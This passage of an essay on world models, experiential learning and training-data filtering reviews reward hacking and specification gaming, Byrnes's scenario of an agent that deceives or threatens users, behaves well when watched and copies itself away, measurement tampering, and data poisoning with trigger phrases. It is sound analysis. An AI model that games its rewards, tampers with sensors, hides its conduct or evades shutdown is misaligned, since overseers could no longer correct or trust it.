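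In four physics simulators, the method raised the share of variation in these alternative outcomes that the model could explain from 38–46% to 86–96%, without extra data or training. The researchers also proved that a model trained only on what did happen can't answer questions about alternative outcomes by itself, however much data it has. The improvement therefore came from better use of the same recordings, which supports LeCun's view that some reasoning can grow out of a world model. But the questions were all about physical outcomes.

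TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA, an early version of LeCun's hierarchy. Its upper levels predict further into the future, and their predictions become goals for the levels below. This could help a robot plan a long task, but it is far from predicting what a society will do.

### Text as a record of thinking

Levine used Plato's cave differently in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). In his version, the shadows come from human minds. He wanted to explain why models that predict video had not gained the abilities of models that predict text, even though the two tasks are so similar.

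Levine attributes the success of language models to copying what people worked out from experience and wrote down. He calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The competing view, that language models learn as people do, is tempting because scientists prefer a simple theory that explains a lot. By copying, a language model can acquire some human concepts without having the ability that people used to form them, but a video model has no written conclusions to copy.

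Suppose an engineer inspects a cracked bridge. Her report describes the crack, rules out rust and poor concrete, and concludes that the trucks crossing the bridge are too heavy. A language model that has learned to follow arguments like hers can better predict how the report ends. A film of the bridge shows only the crack and the trucks, not her reasoning, so a video model would have to work out the cause itself.

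LeCun explains the gap differently. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. If he is right, video models could catch up once they stop predicting pixels. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) suggest that the gap exists because developers had used video generation mostly for entertainment and neglected its other uses.

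If LeCun is right, models like V-JEPA 2 should start to reason about more than physical events as they grow, even if they are never trained on text. If Levine is right, they should get better at handling objects but not acquire much of the reasoning that people have put into writing.

So far the evidence fits Levine somewhat better. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion parameters so that it could answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about short videos. V-JEPA 2 supplied a description of the video, but the system needed the language model to understand the question and answer it. V-JEPA 2 has only 1.2 billion parameters, so its size could also explain part of the gap.

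*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Google DeepMind, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that the company's video generator, Veo 3, could solve mazes and symmetry puzzles without being specifically trained to. So a video model can do some kinds of reasoning. But mazes suit a video model well, because every step of the solution is a line in the picture. Veo 3 also follows written instructions, so the result doesn't show what a model could learn from video without language.

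### Do words and pictures lead to the same concepts?

Levine's argument would matter less if models trained on different data ended up with the same concepts. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed something close to this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Mineault (2026) summarises it in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* as the claim that networks trained on large and diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations. He adds that much of the later work disputes whether this always holds.

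Researchers test the hypothesis with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they list the other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar, then use a language model to do the same for its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, the family of models that includes V-JEPA 2. The proof covers models that learn from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions for one picture. If one such model learns from text and another from images, they will learn the same representation apart from a rotation, like two maps of a city with north pointing in different directions. Ordinary language models instead learn from neighbouring parts of a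 document, which often don't describe the same scene.

The researchers then trained a small text model with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. It agreed with vision models more closely than much larger language models did, scoring 0.184 against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.151 for Llama-3-70B, according to a summary on the PyTorchKR forum. In a comparison on the same text, the new method needed 21.6 million examples to reach the level of agreement next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

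A score of 0.184 is still low. If each model listed its 10 closest matches from a set of 1,024, the lists would share fewer than two items on average, though random lists would share only about 0.1. The text also gave the small model an unusual advantage. Another model had written most of the descriptions with help from CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and text, so they were based on what a vision system had already picked out. The proof also assumes idealised conditions, and the researchers did not prove that all of them hold for the training method they used.

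In another test, the text model's representation was used to match pictures to the names of 100 categories without any paired examples. The correct name was among the top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for language models of up to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that text contains more information about how things look than one might expect from LeCun's argument.

These tests don't show the reverse, that physical data can teach what text teaches. They use pictures and descriptions of what is in them, so they measure agreement about things that both a camera and a writer can record. Even a perfect score would not show that a vision model had learned algebra or the rules for cancelling a contract.

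### Most new world models also use text

Developers are already building world models while this debate continues. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data together. PAN 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action, then predicts a video of the result. Odyssey-3, from the Californian company Odyssey, learned from internet videos with written descriptions of events, recordings of video games with the players' key presses, and physics simulations.

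Odyssey's results show how well some physical knowledge transfers. Inc. Russia reports that a controller trained on about two hours of recordings from the game *GTA V* could play *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. The model averaged 63.37 points on a test of physical behaviour. Odyssey also advertised 66.1, but that score came from a single run in which the company's method chose one of eight videos for each task.

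Text helps these models connect words to events, so that a user can ask for a glass to fall. To test whether video also helps with language, a developer could train two models on the same text, add video to one model's training, and compare them on written problems about law or algebra. Better scores in physics or a second video game wouldn't show that video helps with language.

### Learning contract law from cameras

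The lawyer's rubric described earlier was for a contract that let a buyer cancel only if her supplier still hadn't delivered 30 days after a written warning. Suppose a developer tries to teach a model contract law from silent video of thousands of offices, warehouses and courtrooms, with every document too blurred to read.

The model could still learn a lot about business from footage. For example, the footage might show two people signing a piece of paper, after which trucks begin to arrive. When the trucks are late, someone sends a letter, and the supplier either speeds up or stops coming. With enough examples like this, the model could predict how people usually react to a late delivery.

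The model would have much more trouble with the 30-day rule. A buyer who cancels and turns away a truck on day 29 breaks her contract, but she has the right to do so on day 31, and the two scenes at the warehouse gate look the same. The model might eventually learn that buyers who cancel before day 30 are more likely to end up in court. But the next contract might use 60 days instead, and the only difference would be a number on a page that the camera can't read.

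Many contract clauses never take effect. A contract may specify who pays if the supplier's factory burns down, but most factories don't burn down, and footage of a factory operating normally doesn't show who would have paid. The reasons for a court's decision are just as hard to film. A judge might rule that the buyer lost her right to cancel because she had accepted late deliveries before, but a silent recording would show only a person talking.

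Physical data could help settle the facts of a case. If a supplier blames a storm for a late delivery, a counterfactual world model might estimate when the truck would have arrived had it left a day earlier. But whether the storm excuses the delay depends on the contract and the law.

With sharper cameras and microphones, the model could learn all of this by reading the contract and listening to the judge. It would then be learning from human language, captured as pixels and sound. Recorded meetings and hearings could therefore be a valuable new source of human language, but they would not remove the need for it. An agent that learned from the results of its own actions, as the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose, could discover that it had lost a lawsuit, but would still need the court's judgment to find out why.

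### Which text could recordings replace?

Physical data has a clear advantage over text for teaching practical skills. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that Eric Xing, president of the university behind PAN 2, compares learning such skills from text to learning to swim from theory. Browning and LeCun point out that people also learn many social customs by imitation, from preparing food to keeping the peace in a tense situation. A camera can record much of this behaviour, but it often can't capture what people meant by it.

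| Kind of text | What physical data could do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of how objects move, fit together or break | Replace most of it for a robot | Recordings contain far more detail |
| Instructions for cooking, repairs or nursing | Supplement it | Footage shows the movements, but often not the reasons or hidden dangers |
| Accounts of how people behave | Supplement it | Cameras record actions and expressions, but not promises or motives |
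| Scientific papers | Supplement them | Sensors provide new measurements, while the papers explain and dispute them |
| Mathematics | Replace very little | Proofs are symbolic, though programs can check many of them |
| Laws, contracts and philosophical arguments | Not replace them | Their content depends on the meaning of words |

Even in the first row, a chatbot would need some text to learn what people call the objects and to answer questions about them.

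Recordings might also reduce the amount of text a model needs on subjects it can't learn from recordings alone. A law student reads a tiny fraction of the text in Llama 3's training set. She may manage with so little partly because she already knows from experience what a delivery, a delay and a broken glass are. If video could give a model the same background, a smaller collection of contracts and judgments might be enough to teach it the law.

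## Can sensor readings take the place of human feedback?

An agent can learn from recordings what will happen to a glass, but it still needs a reward to learn which outcomes to prefer. Most rewards today depend on people who rate answers, write rubrics or set exam questions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from the measured results of their own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

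### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton call the usual source of rewards "human prejudgement" because an expert scores a proposal, such as a recipe or a plan for an experiment, before anyone has tried it. They object that an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, for example, commentators at first took one of its best moves for a mistake. Training a program on their ratings instead of on wins and losses would have taught it to avoid the move.

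Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which are computed from consequences such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or a factory's error rate. They also count people's reports of consequences as grounded, such as a user saying that the cake was tasty or that a headache has eased. So their proposal keeps some human feedback, but people would give it after seeing the result rather than before.

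The proposed agents would also learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot usually carries little from one conversation to the next. An agent that teaches a language could notice in March that the exercises it set in January had not worked. It could also set lessons that lower this week's test score but raise the score at the end of the year. The agents would use a world model to predict the results of their actions, such as whether recommending a gym would improve someone's sleep.

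Silver and Sutton's best recent evidence is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-standard score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But that program can determine whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a lower resting heart rate doesn't establish whether someone is fit. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of AlphaProof's kind failed to move from closed problems to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards.

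### A fitness assistant with adjustable goals

To deal with open-ended goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that changes with the user's wishes. They describe it in words, and propose a neural network to compute it, but a weighted sum shows how it works:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a reading and each w is the weight it gets. Learning then happens at two levels:

lower level: find the behaviour π(w) that earns the most reward with weights w

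upper level: find the weights w that make the user most satisfied with π(w)

Suppose someone asks an assistant to improve her fitness. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reward is one point for each beat per minute her resting heart rate falls, one point for each extra thousand steps a day, and w points for each extra hour of sleep a night. The assistant predicts the results of three plans.

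| Plan | Resting heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard daily runs | 6 lower | 1 hour less | 8,000 more | 13 | 9 |
| Brisk walks and an earlier bedtime | 3 lower | 1 hour more | 4,000 more | 8 | 12 |
| Earlier bedtime only | 1 lower | 1.5 hours more | No change | 2.5 | 8.5 |

With w at 1, the assistant recommends the runs. After two weeks the user is exhausted and rates the plan 3 out of 10, so the upper level raises w to 5. The walks now score highest, and two weeks later she rates them 8. The runs score 14 − w and the walks score 7 + w, so the walks score higher than the runs whenever w is above 3.5. Over the four weeks, she gave two ratings, while a tracker logging her heart rate every minute would have recorded about 40,000 readings. A small amount of human data could therefore direct a large amount of automatic learning.

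The upper level is harder than it looks in the example. A rating of 3 doesn't show which weight was wrong. The assistant could try other weights, but each trial takes two weeks, so ten trials would take almost five months. The user could speed this up by saying that she is exhausted, if the assistant can connect exhaustion with sleep. An agent would most easily learn that connection from human writing. Someone also has to choose the readings, and changing the weights can't make up for a missing reading. If nothing measures whether she enjoys the exercise, the assistant can't account for her enjoyment until her ratings fall.

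### What Ineffable Intelligence has shown

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue these ideas at his own company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. He aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia and said the system would have no pretraining and would not imitate people. The method they describe is more radical than the one in Silver's paper with Sutton, which expected agents to learn "predominantly" from experience and so left room for human text.

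Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion for this plan in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round. Sovereign AI, a British state investor, is giving it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. It had no established product when it raised the money, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted, and it does not appear to have published any experimental results.

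Huang and Lin's evidence comes from Silver's earlier work on Go. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player with that advantage should win more than 99.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that a program can learn Go without human examples. But programmers can simulate Go perfectly and score every game exactly, and they can't do either for a headache or a warming climate.

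Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulator. Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, whose approach seems to conflict with relying on one. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the founders' view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep learning from it directly. If the founders are right, an agent that learns in Ineffable's simulator would still have much to learn outside it.

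### Who decides whether a robot succeeded?

Robots are a better test than Go because they act in the physical world and can fail in ways nobody simulated. In several recent systems, people no longer rate each movement, but they still define success and often help the robot reach it.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a method called HIL-SERL to teach robot arms tasks such as inserting memory into a computer's motherboard and fitting a timing belt. For most tasks, a small image classifier gave the reward, which was 1 if the camera picture looked like success and 0 otherwise. The researchers typically trained the classifier on about 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure. They also gave the robot 20 to 30 demonstrations.

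An operator then watched the robot practise and took over when it got stuck, stepping in less often as it improved. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots that had learned by imitation. The camera could replace ratings because a picture shows fairly clearly whether a memory module is in its slot. A classifier that wrongly accepts some pictures rewards the robot for producing them, so the researchers sometimes had to add examples of the classifier's mistakes.

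Researchers at Google DeepMind got a reward from demonstrations instead. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model to predict how many steps remained until a person would have finished the task. If d is that prediction, then

reward for a movement = d before − d after

If the model predicts 40 remaining steps before a movement and 37 after it, the reward is 3. The rewards for a whole attempt add up to the first prediction minus the last, so a robot gains nothing by pushing a block back and forth. It can still gain by reaching a position where the model wrongly predicts that few or no steps remain.

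With this reward and minimal human supervision, a group of robots practised pushing blocks on a table. Adding about 10% to the total robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The robots also learned to push a banana, which the block demonstrations did not cover. This is good evidence that practice can be a more efficient way to improve than further imitation, though the measure of progress came from people's demonstrations.

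Physical Intelligence relied more on people for π*0.6 (2025), a model it trained to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty for failing, so quick successes scored best. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained. If it predicted 60 steps, and after two steps predicted 55 more, the robot was three steps ahead of the prediction and those movements counted as good. The company also trained the model on demonstrations and on corrections from operators who took over during an attempt. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

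In one experiment, the company counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up. The model's success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections. If each attempt took two minutes and each label took five seconds, the 40 hours of practice would have required 100 minutes of labeling. The collar rule was a preference, so camera data could not have revealed it.

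The same approach has since worked on more delicate jobs. *GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a robot that threads a lace through the eyelets of a shoe. The researchers used success and failure to judge people's demonstrations as well as the robot's own attempts, and discarded the parts of the demonstrations that made no progress. With this filtering, mirrored copies of the data and further practice on the robot, the success rate rose from 45.7% to 83.3%.

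These tasks all take minutes, and a person can easily see whether they went well. They support the claim that a few judgements of outcomes can guide a lot of practice, but they don't test a reward based on someone's health over several years.

### Gaming the fitness score

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. He works full time on making this kind of AI safe, and he thinks the rewards Silver and Sutton propose would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

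His first argument concerns specification gaming, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Byrnes suggests that a fitness assistant could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter registered two steps a second all day, it would add 172,800 steps and score about 173 points in the earlier example, compared with 12 for the walks.

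Changing the weights wouldn't solve this. The walks would score higher than the shaker only if each extra hour of sleep were worth about 166 points, and the assistant could then earn over 1,300 points by drugging the user to sleep eight hours longer. A better tracker might detect the shaker, but another shortcut could then score highest.

The user's rating is supposed to catch such cheating. Byrnes replies that the rating is also a signal, so a capable agent could raise it by deceiving or threatening the user. He calls the set of possible weights a "snake pit" because choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help if every choice is dangerous. He admits guessing some details of the two-level scheme, which Silver and Sutton only sketch, but his objection applies to any version that rewards the agent for good ratings without checking how it got them.

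### Goals that fit only the training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was right throughout training. Suppose a table-clearing robot practises only in kitchens where every dirty cup is red. Its learned goal might be to remove red objects, because doing so always earned the reward. In a new kitchen it could clear away a red phone and leave a dirty white cup. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

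This can happen because an agent that plans ahead has to estimate a plan's value before carrying it out. It bases the estimate on what it learned from past rewards, so the estimate may be wrong for a plan unlike any it has tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though taking it would trigger the brain's own reward. Some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. That is sensible for a person, but a developer should worry about an agent that acts the same way, because it might alter its own reward to protect the goals it already has.

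Developers normally fix such mistakes by trial and error. They train the agent, watch what it does, turn it off if it does something wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. The method would fail once an agent could predict that its developers might turn it off and plan around them. The agent might behave well while they watched and copy itself to another computer when it could, and by then it would be too late to correct the reward.

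Byrnes thinks this danger is much greater for agents that learn from scratch than for today's language models. A pretrained model imitates human text, so when it acts kindly it is partly copying how people behave. An agent that learns only from rewards could observe the same kindness and learn how kind people act without gaining a reason to act that way itself. His argument applies more to Ineffable's plan than to π*0.6, which started from a pretrained model and copied people's demonstrations.

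### Replies to Byrnes

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that an adjustable reward is safer than a fixed one because people could correct it when they saw signs of trouble. If an agent told to make paperclips started to use up the world's resources, the first signs of human concern would change its goal. People similarly revise targets that employees have learned to game. But Silver and Sutton say this can't guarantee that the agent's goals will match people's, and they expect long-running agents to give people fewer chances to intervene.

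They also note that the physical world slows learning, since a drug trial, for example, takes months or years. This would give people more time to notice a mistake in medicine or robotics, but much less time in software, where an agent can see the result of an action within seconds.

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Sutton's own paper predicts the abilities of future agents from how their algorithms work, and that people can predict the agents' motives in the same way.

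A commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve reward gaming anyway to build very capable agents. An agent that constantly cheats isn't much use, so commercial pressure would lead developers to build the tools needed for safety. Byrnes accepts that ordinary debugging can probably stop current models from cheating openly, but he doubts it would work on an agent that can hide its cheating.

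A more cautious option is to reward an agent only for short-term results, so that it gains nothing from a long secret plan. Other researchers at Google DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA, in which an overseer also scores whether each step seems wise for the future. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for the most capable systems. It would also bring back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid, so a developer might have to choose between an agent that finds strategies people don't understand and one whose strategies people can approve in advance.

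Byrnes makes a good case that every reward formula suggested so far can go wrong. He is less convincing when he says that a capable agent of this kind would almost certainly betray people, because no such agent exists and his argument depends on how he expects it to learn. Still, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to build one. Silver and Sutton say that people could "often" correct a bad reward, but that is a weak assurance if a single failure could be permanent.

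### A reading is not the outcome

An agent can exploit a sensor without deceiving anyone. Suppose a robot is clearing a table, and a broken glass is as bad as 200 seconds of delay. Sweeping everything into a tray scores −70 (−10 for time and −60 for expected breakage), while lifting each item separately scores −42 (−40 for time and −2 for expected breakage). Lifting is therefore better, even though it takes longer.

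Now suppose a microphone detects the breakages, and a rug muffles nine out of ten breakages when the robot sweeps toward the rug. The measured score for sweeping rises to −10 − 6 = −16, although just as many glasses break. Reinforcement learning would favour sweeping toward the rug, even if the robot had no concept of a microphone.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores a harder version, in which a hypothetical AI operates a vault to protect a diamond. The controls are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the AI's plans by looking at camera footage. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, so a reward based on it would be as high for that plan as for one that kept the diamond safe.

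The AI's internal predictions might contain the information that the diamond is gone, so a developer could train a second program to read those predictions and answer "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but training on those answers could produce either of two kinds of program. One reports what the predictions imply about the diamond, and the other reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree in every case people can check and disagree only when the footage is misleading, which is when the developer needs the truth. The three researchers considered many ways to train the first kind of program and found a possible failure in each.

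More sensors would make the fraud harder. The owner could add a scale under the diamond and an alarm on the door, and the thief would have to leave an equal weight on the scale and disable the alarm. But the reward still depends only on the readings, so a plan that fools all three sensors scores as well as one that protects the diamond. Manipulating several readings to make a result look good is called measurement tampering.

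Human judgement has the same weakness when people see only what a camera shows. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained on people's preferences to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Replacing the raters with an automatic check doesn't remove the problem, since language models also learned to exploit automatic scorers in experiments in 2026.

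Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a program could detect the fraud. They built four text datasets, including a simplified version of the vault. Each case has several measurements of whether something happened, and in some cases they are all positive even though it didn't happen. The detector can learn from a trusted set of easier cases without tampering, and then has to distinguish real successes from faked ones when all the measurements are positive.

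The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible performance. The researchers had also built the tampering into the data, and an agent searching for new ways to fool its sensors could be harder to catch. The result is encouraging mainly because it suggests that a few reliable checks could help identify false readings among many unreliable ones. For the table-clearing robot, someone could count the glasses after a sample of attempts and compare the count with what the microphone detected.

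## What happens when models train on text nobody has checked?

Nobody could read all the text used to train a large language model, so developers rely on programs to remove what they don't want it to learn. These programs make mistakes, and some unwanted effects come from text that no reader would object to.

### Filtering a very large collection

Developers filter text in stages, starting with the check that needs the least computing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to remove text related to biological weapons from a collection of 550 billion tokens. A program first kept every document that contained fewer than two words or phrases from a list of technical terms, which covered about 92% of the documents in the main dataset. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be unwanted. The researchers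 had trained it on about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts and others by a language model.

The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. At the same rate, filtering Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 41 days on 80 chips, or less than two days on 2,000.

People can then read a sample of what is left, but a sample reveals very little about rare documents. Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, a million of them harmful, and a classifier misses 1% of the harmful ones, leaving 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes 990,000 of those. A person who reads 1,000 of the remaining 98 million documents at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one. If they find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300,000 are left. Readers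 would learn more from the documents the classifier scored closest to its cutoff, though they would still miss any harmful ones it had scored as clearly harmless.

A developer can make the classifier stricter, but it will then discard more good text. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this trade-off in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but the models then became somewhat worse at other subjects.

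Deciding what counts as harmful is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but notes that harmfulness depends on context and that web text comes in many languages. For example, a threat that is abusive in a private message can be quoted as evidence in a court judgment.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge developers' own filters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had described precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, says Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexually explicit content and sensitive personal information. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering.

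### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the original collection. They tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

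The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted relearning it for as many as 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within several hundred. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. This is an advantage for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

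The protection is not permanent. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense would stop most individuals but not a government.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text out of the training data became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical tokens worked better than removing whole documents, because a page about farming may contain one useful sentence about disease. The largest model trained with those tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. But they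 warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn from the few examples that slip through. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An AI agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could read them too, which limits how much the model adds, but a model could still explain a passage its user didn't understand.

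Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, reduced the models' ability to use the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood further training followed by questions with the answers supplied.

### Is some bad text worth keeping?

Removing insults and hate speech has produced more mixed results than removing biology text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a filter that discarded about 9% of a dataset. The filter reduced measures of toxic writing by the model by an average of 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

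Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on the same clean web text and deliberately added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan supplied 10% of the training text, the model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But the model also became easier to correct. Further training on an AI model's preferences between answers lowered its score to 27, compared with 39 for the model pretrained only on clean text.

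The difference was larger with steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from a chosen concept while it writes. Weak steering lowered the score to 16 for the model that had seen 4chan and to 36 for the one that hadn't. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity and unrelated ideas in overlapping ways, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those ideas. Training on more examples reduces the overlap.

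The models were small, and the benefit shrank when 4chan's share of the training data rose above 10%. Strong steering reduced toxicity further, to 3, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The results are a good reason to test a filter together with the training that follows it, though they don't make a strong case for ending filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering affects biology and toxicity differently. A model can't work out a precise scientific fact if it never sees the few documents that contain it. An insult requires no special knowledge, so a model can produce one from words it learned elsewhere, and seeing examples of toxic text may help it recognise what to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, it favours strict filtering of dangerous technical details and more selective filtering of bad behaviour.

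### Stories about AI

Web text also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or overpower people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model told that it is an AI assistant behaves like the AIs described in its training text. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

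The researchers then gave each model situations in which an AI had to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. They counted how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' wishes.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
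|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, including in situations that the invented documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because choosing at random would give 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had become less consistent rather than more inclined to misbehave.

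All four models then received the same further training, which included safety examples. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think the extra stories may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct later, much as training on 4chan text seems to have made toxicity easier to correct.

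Developers can therefore probably gain more by adding good examples than by removing gloomy articles and science fiction. Adding them would also take little extra training, since adding the documents during only the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. But the experiment had models choose the better of two written answers, and didn't test whether they behave well during a long task, which is much harder.

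### A few planted documents

Some bad text is added to training data deliberately, to change how a model behaves. This is called data poisoning. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that the number of documents needed to poison a model barely changes with the model's size. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a particular phrase. Planting 100 documents failed, but 250 worked in models of every size, even though the largest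 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could easily miss the problem.

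The 10,000 harmful documents left by the imaginary filter are 40 times as many, but they would not plant a behaviour in this way unless enough of them taught the same response to the same phrase. Filtering still helps against deliberate attacks. If a filter caught 99% of the planted documents, an attacker would have to place 25,000 to get 250 through. But a filter might catch a much smaller share of documents that look ordinary. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure whether text that outsiders add to web pages survives crawling and filtering.

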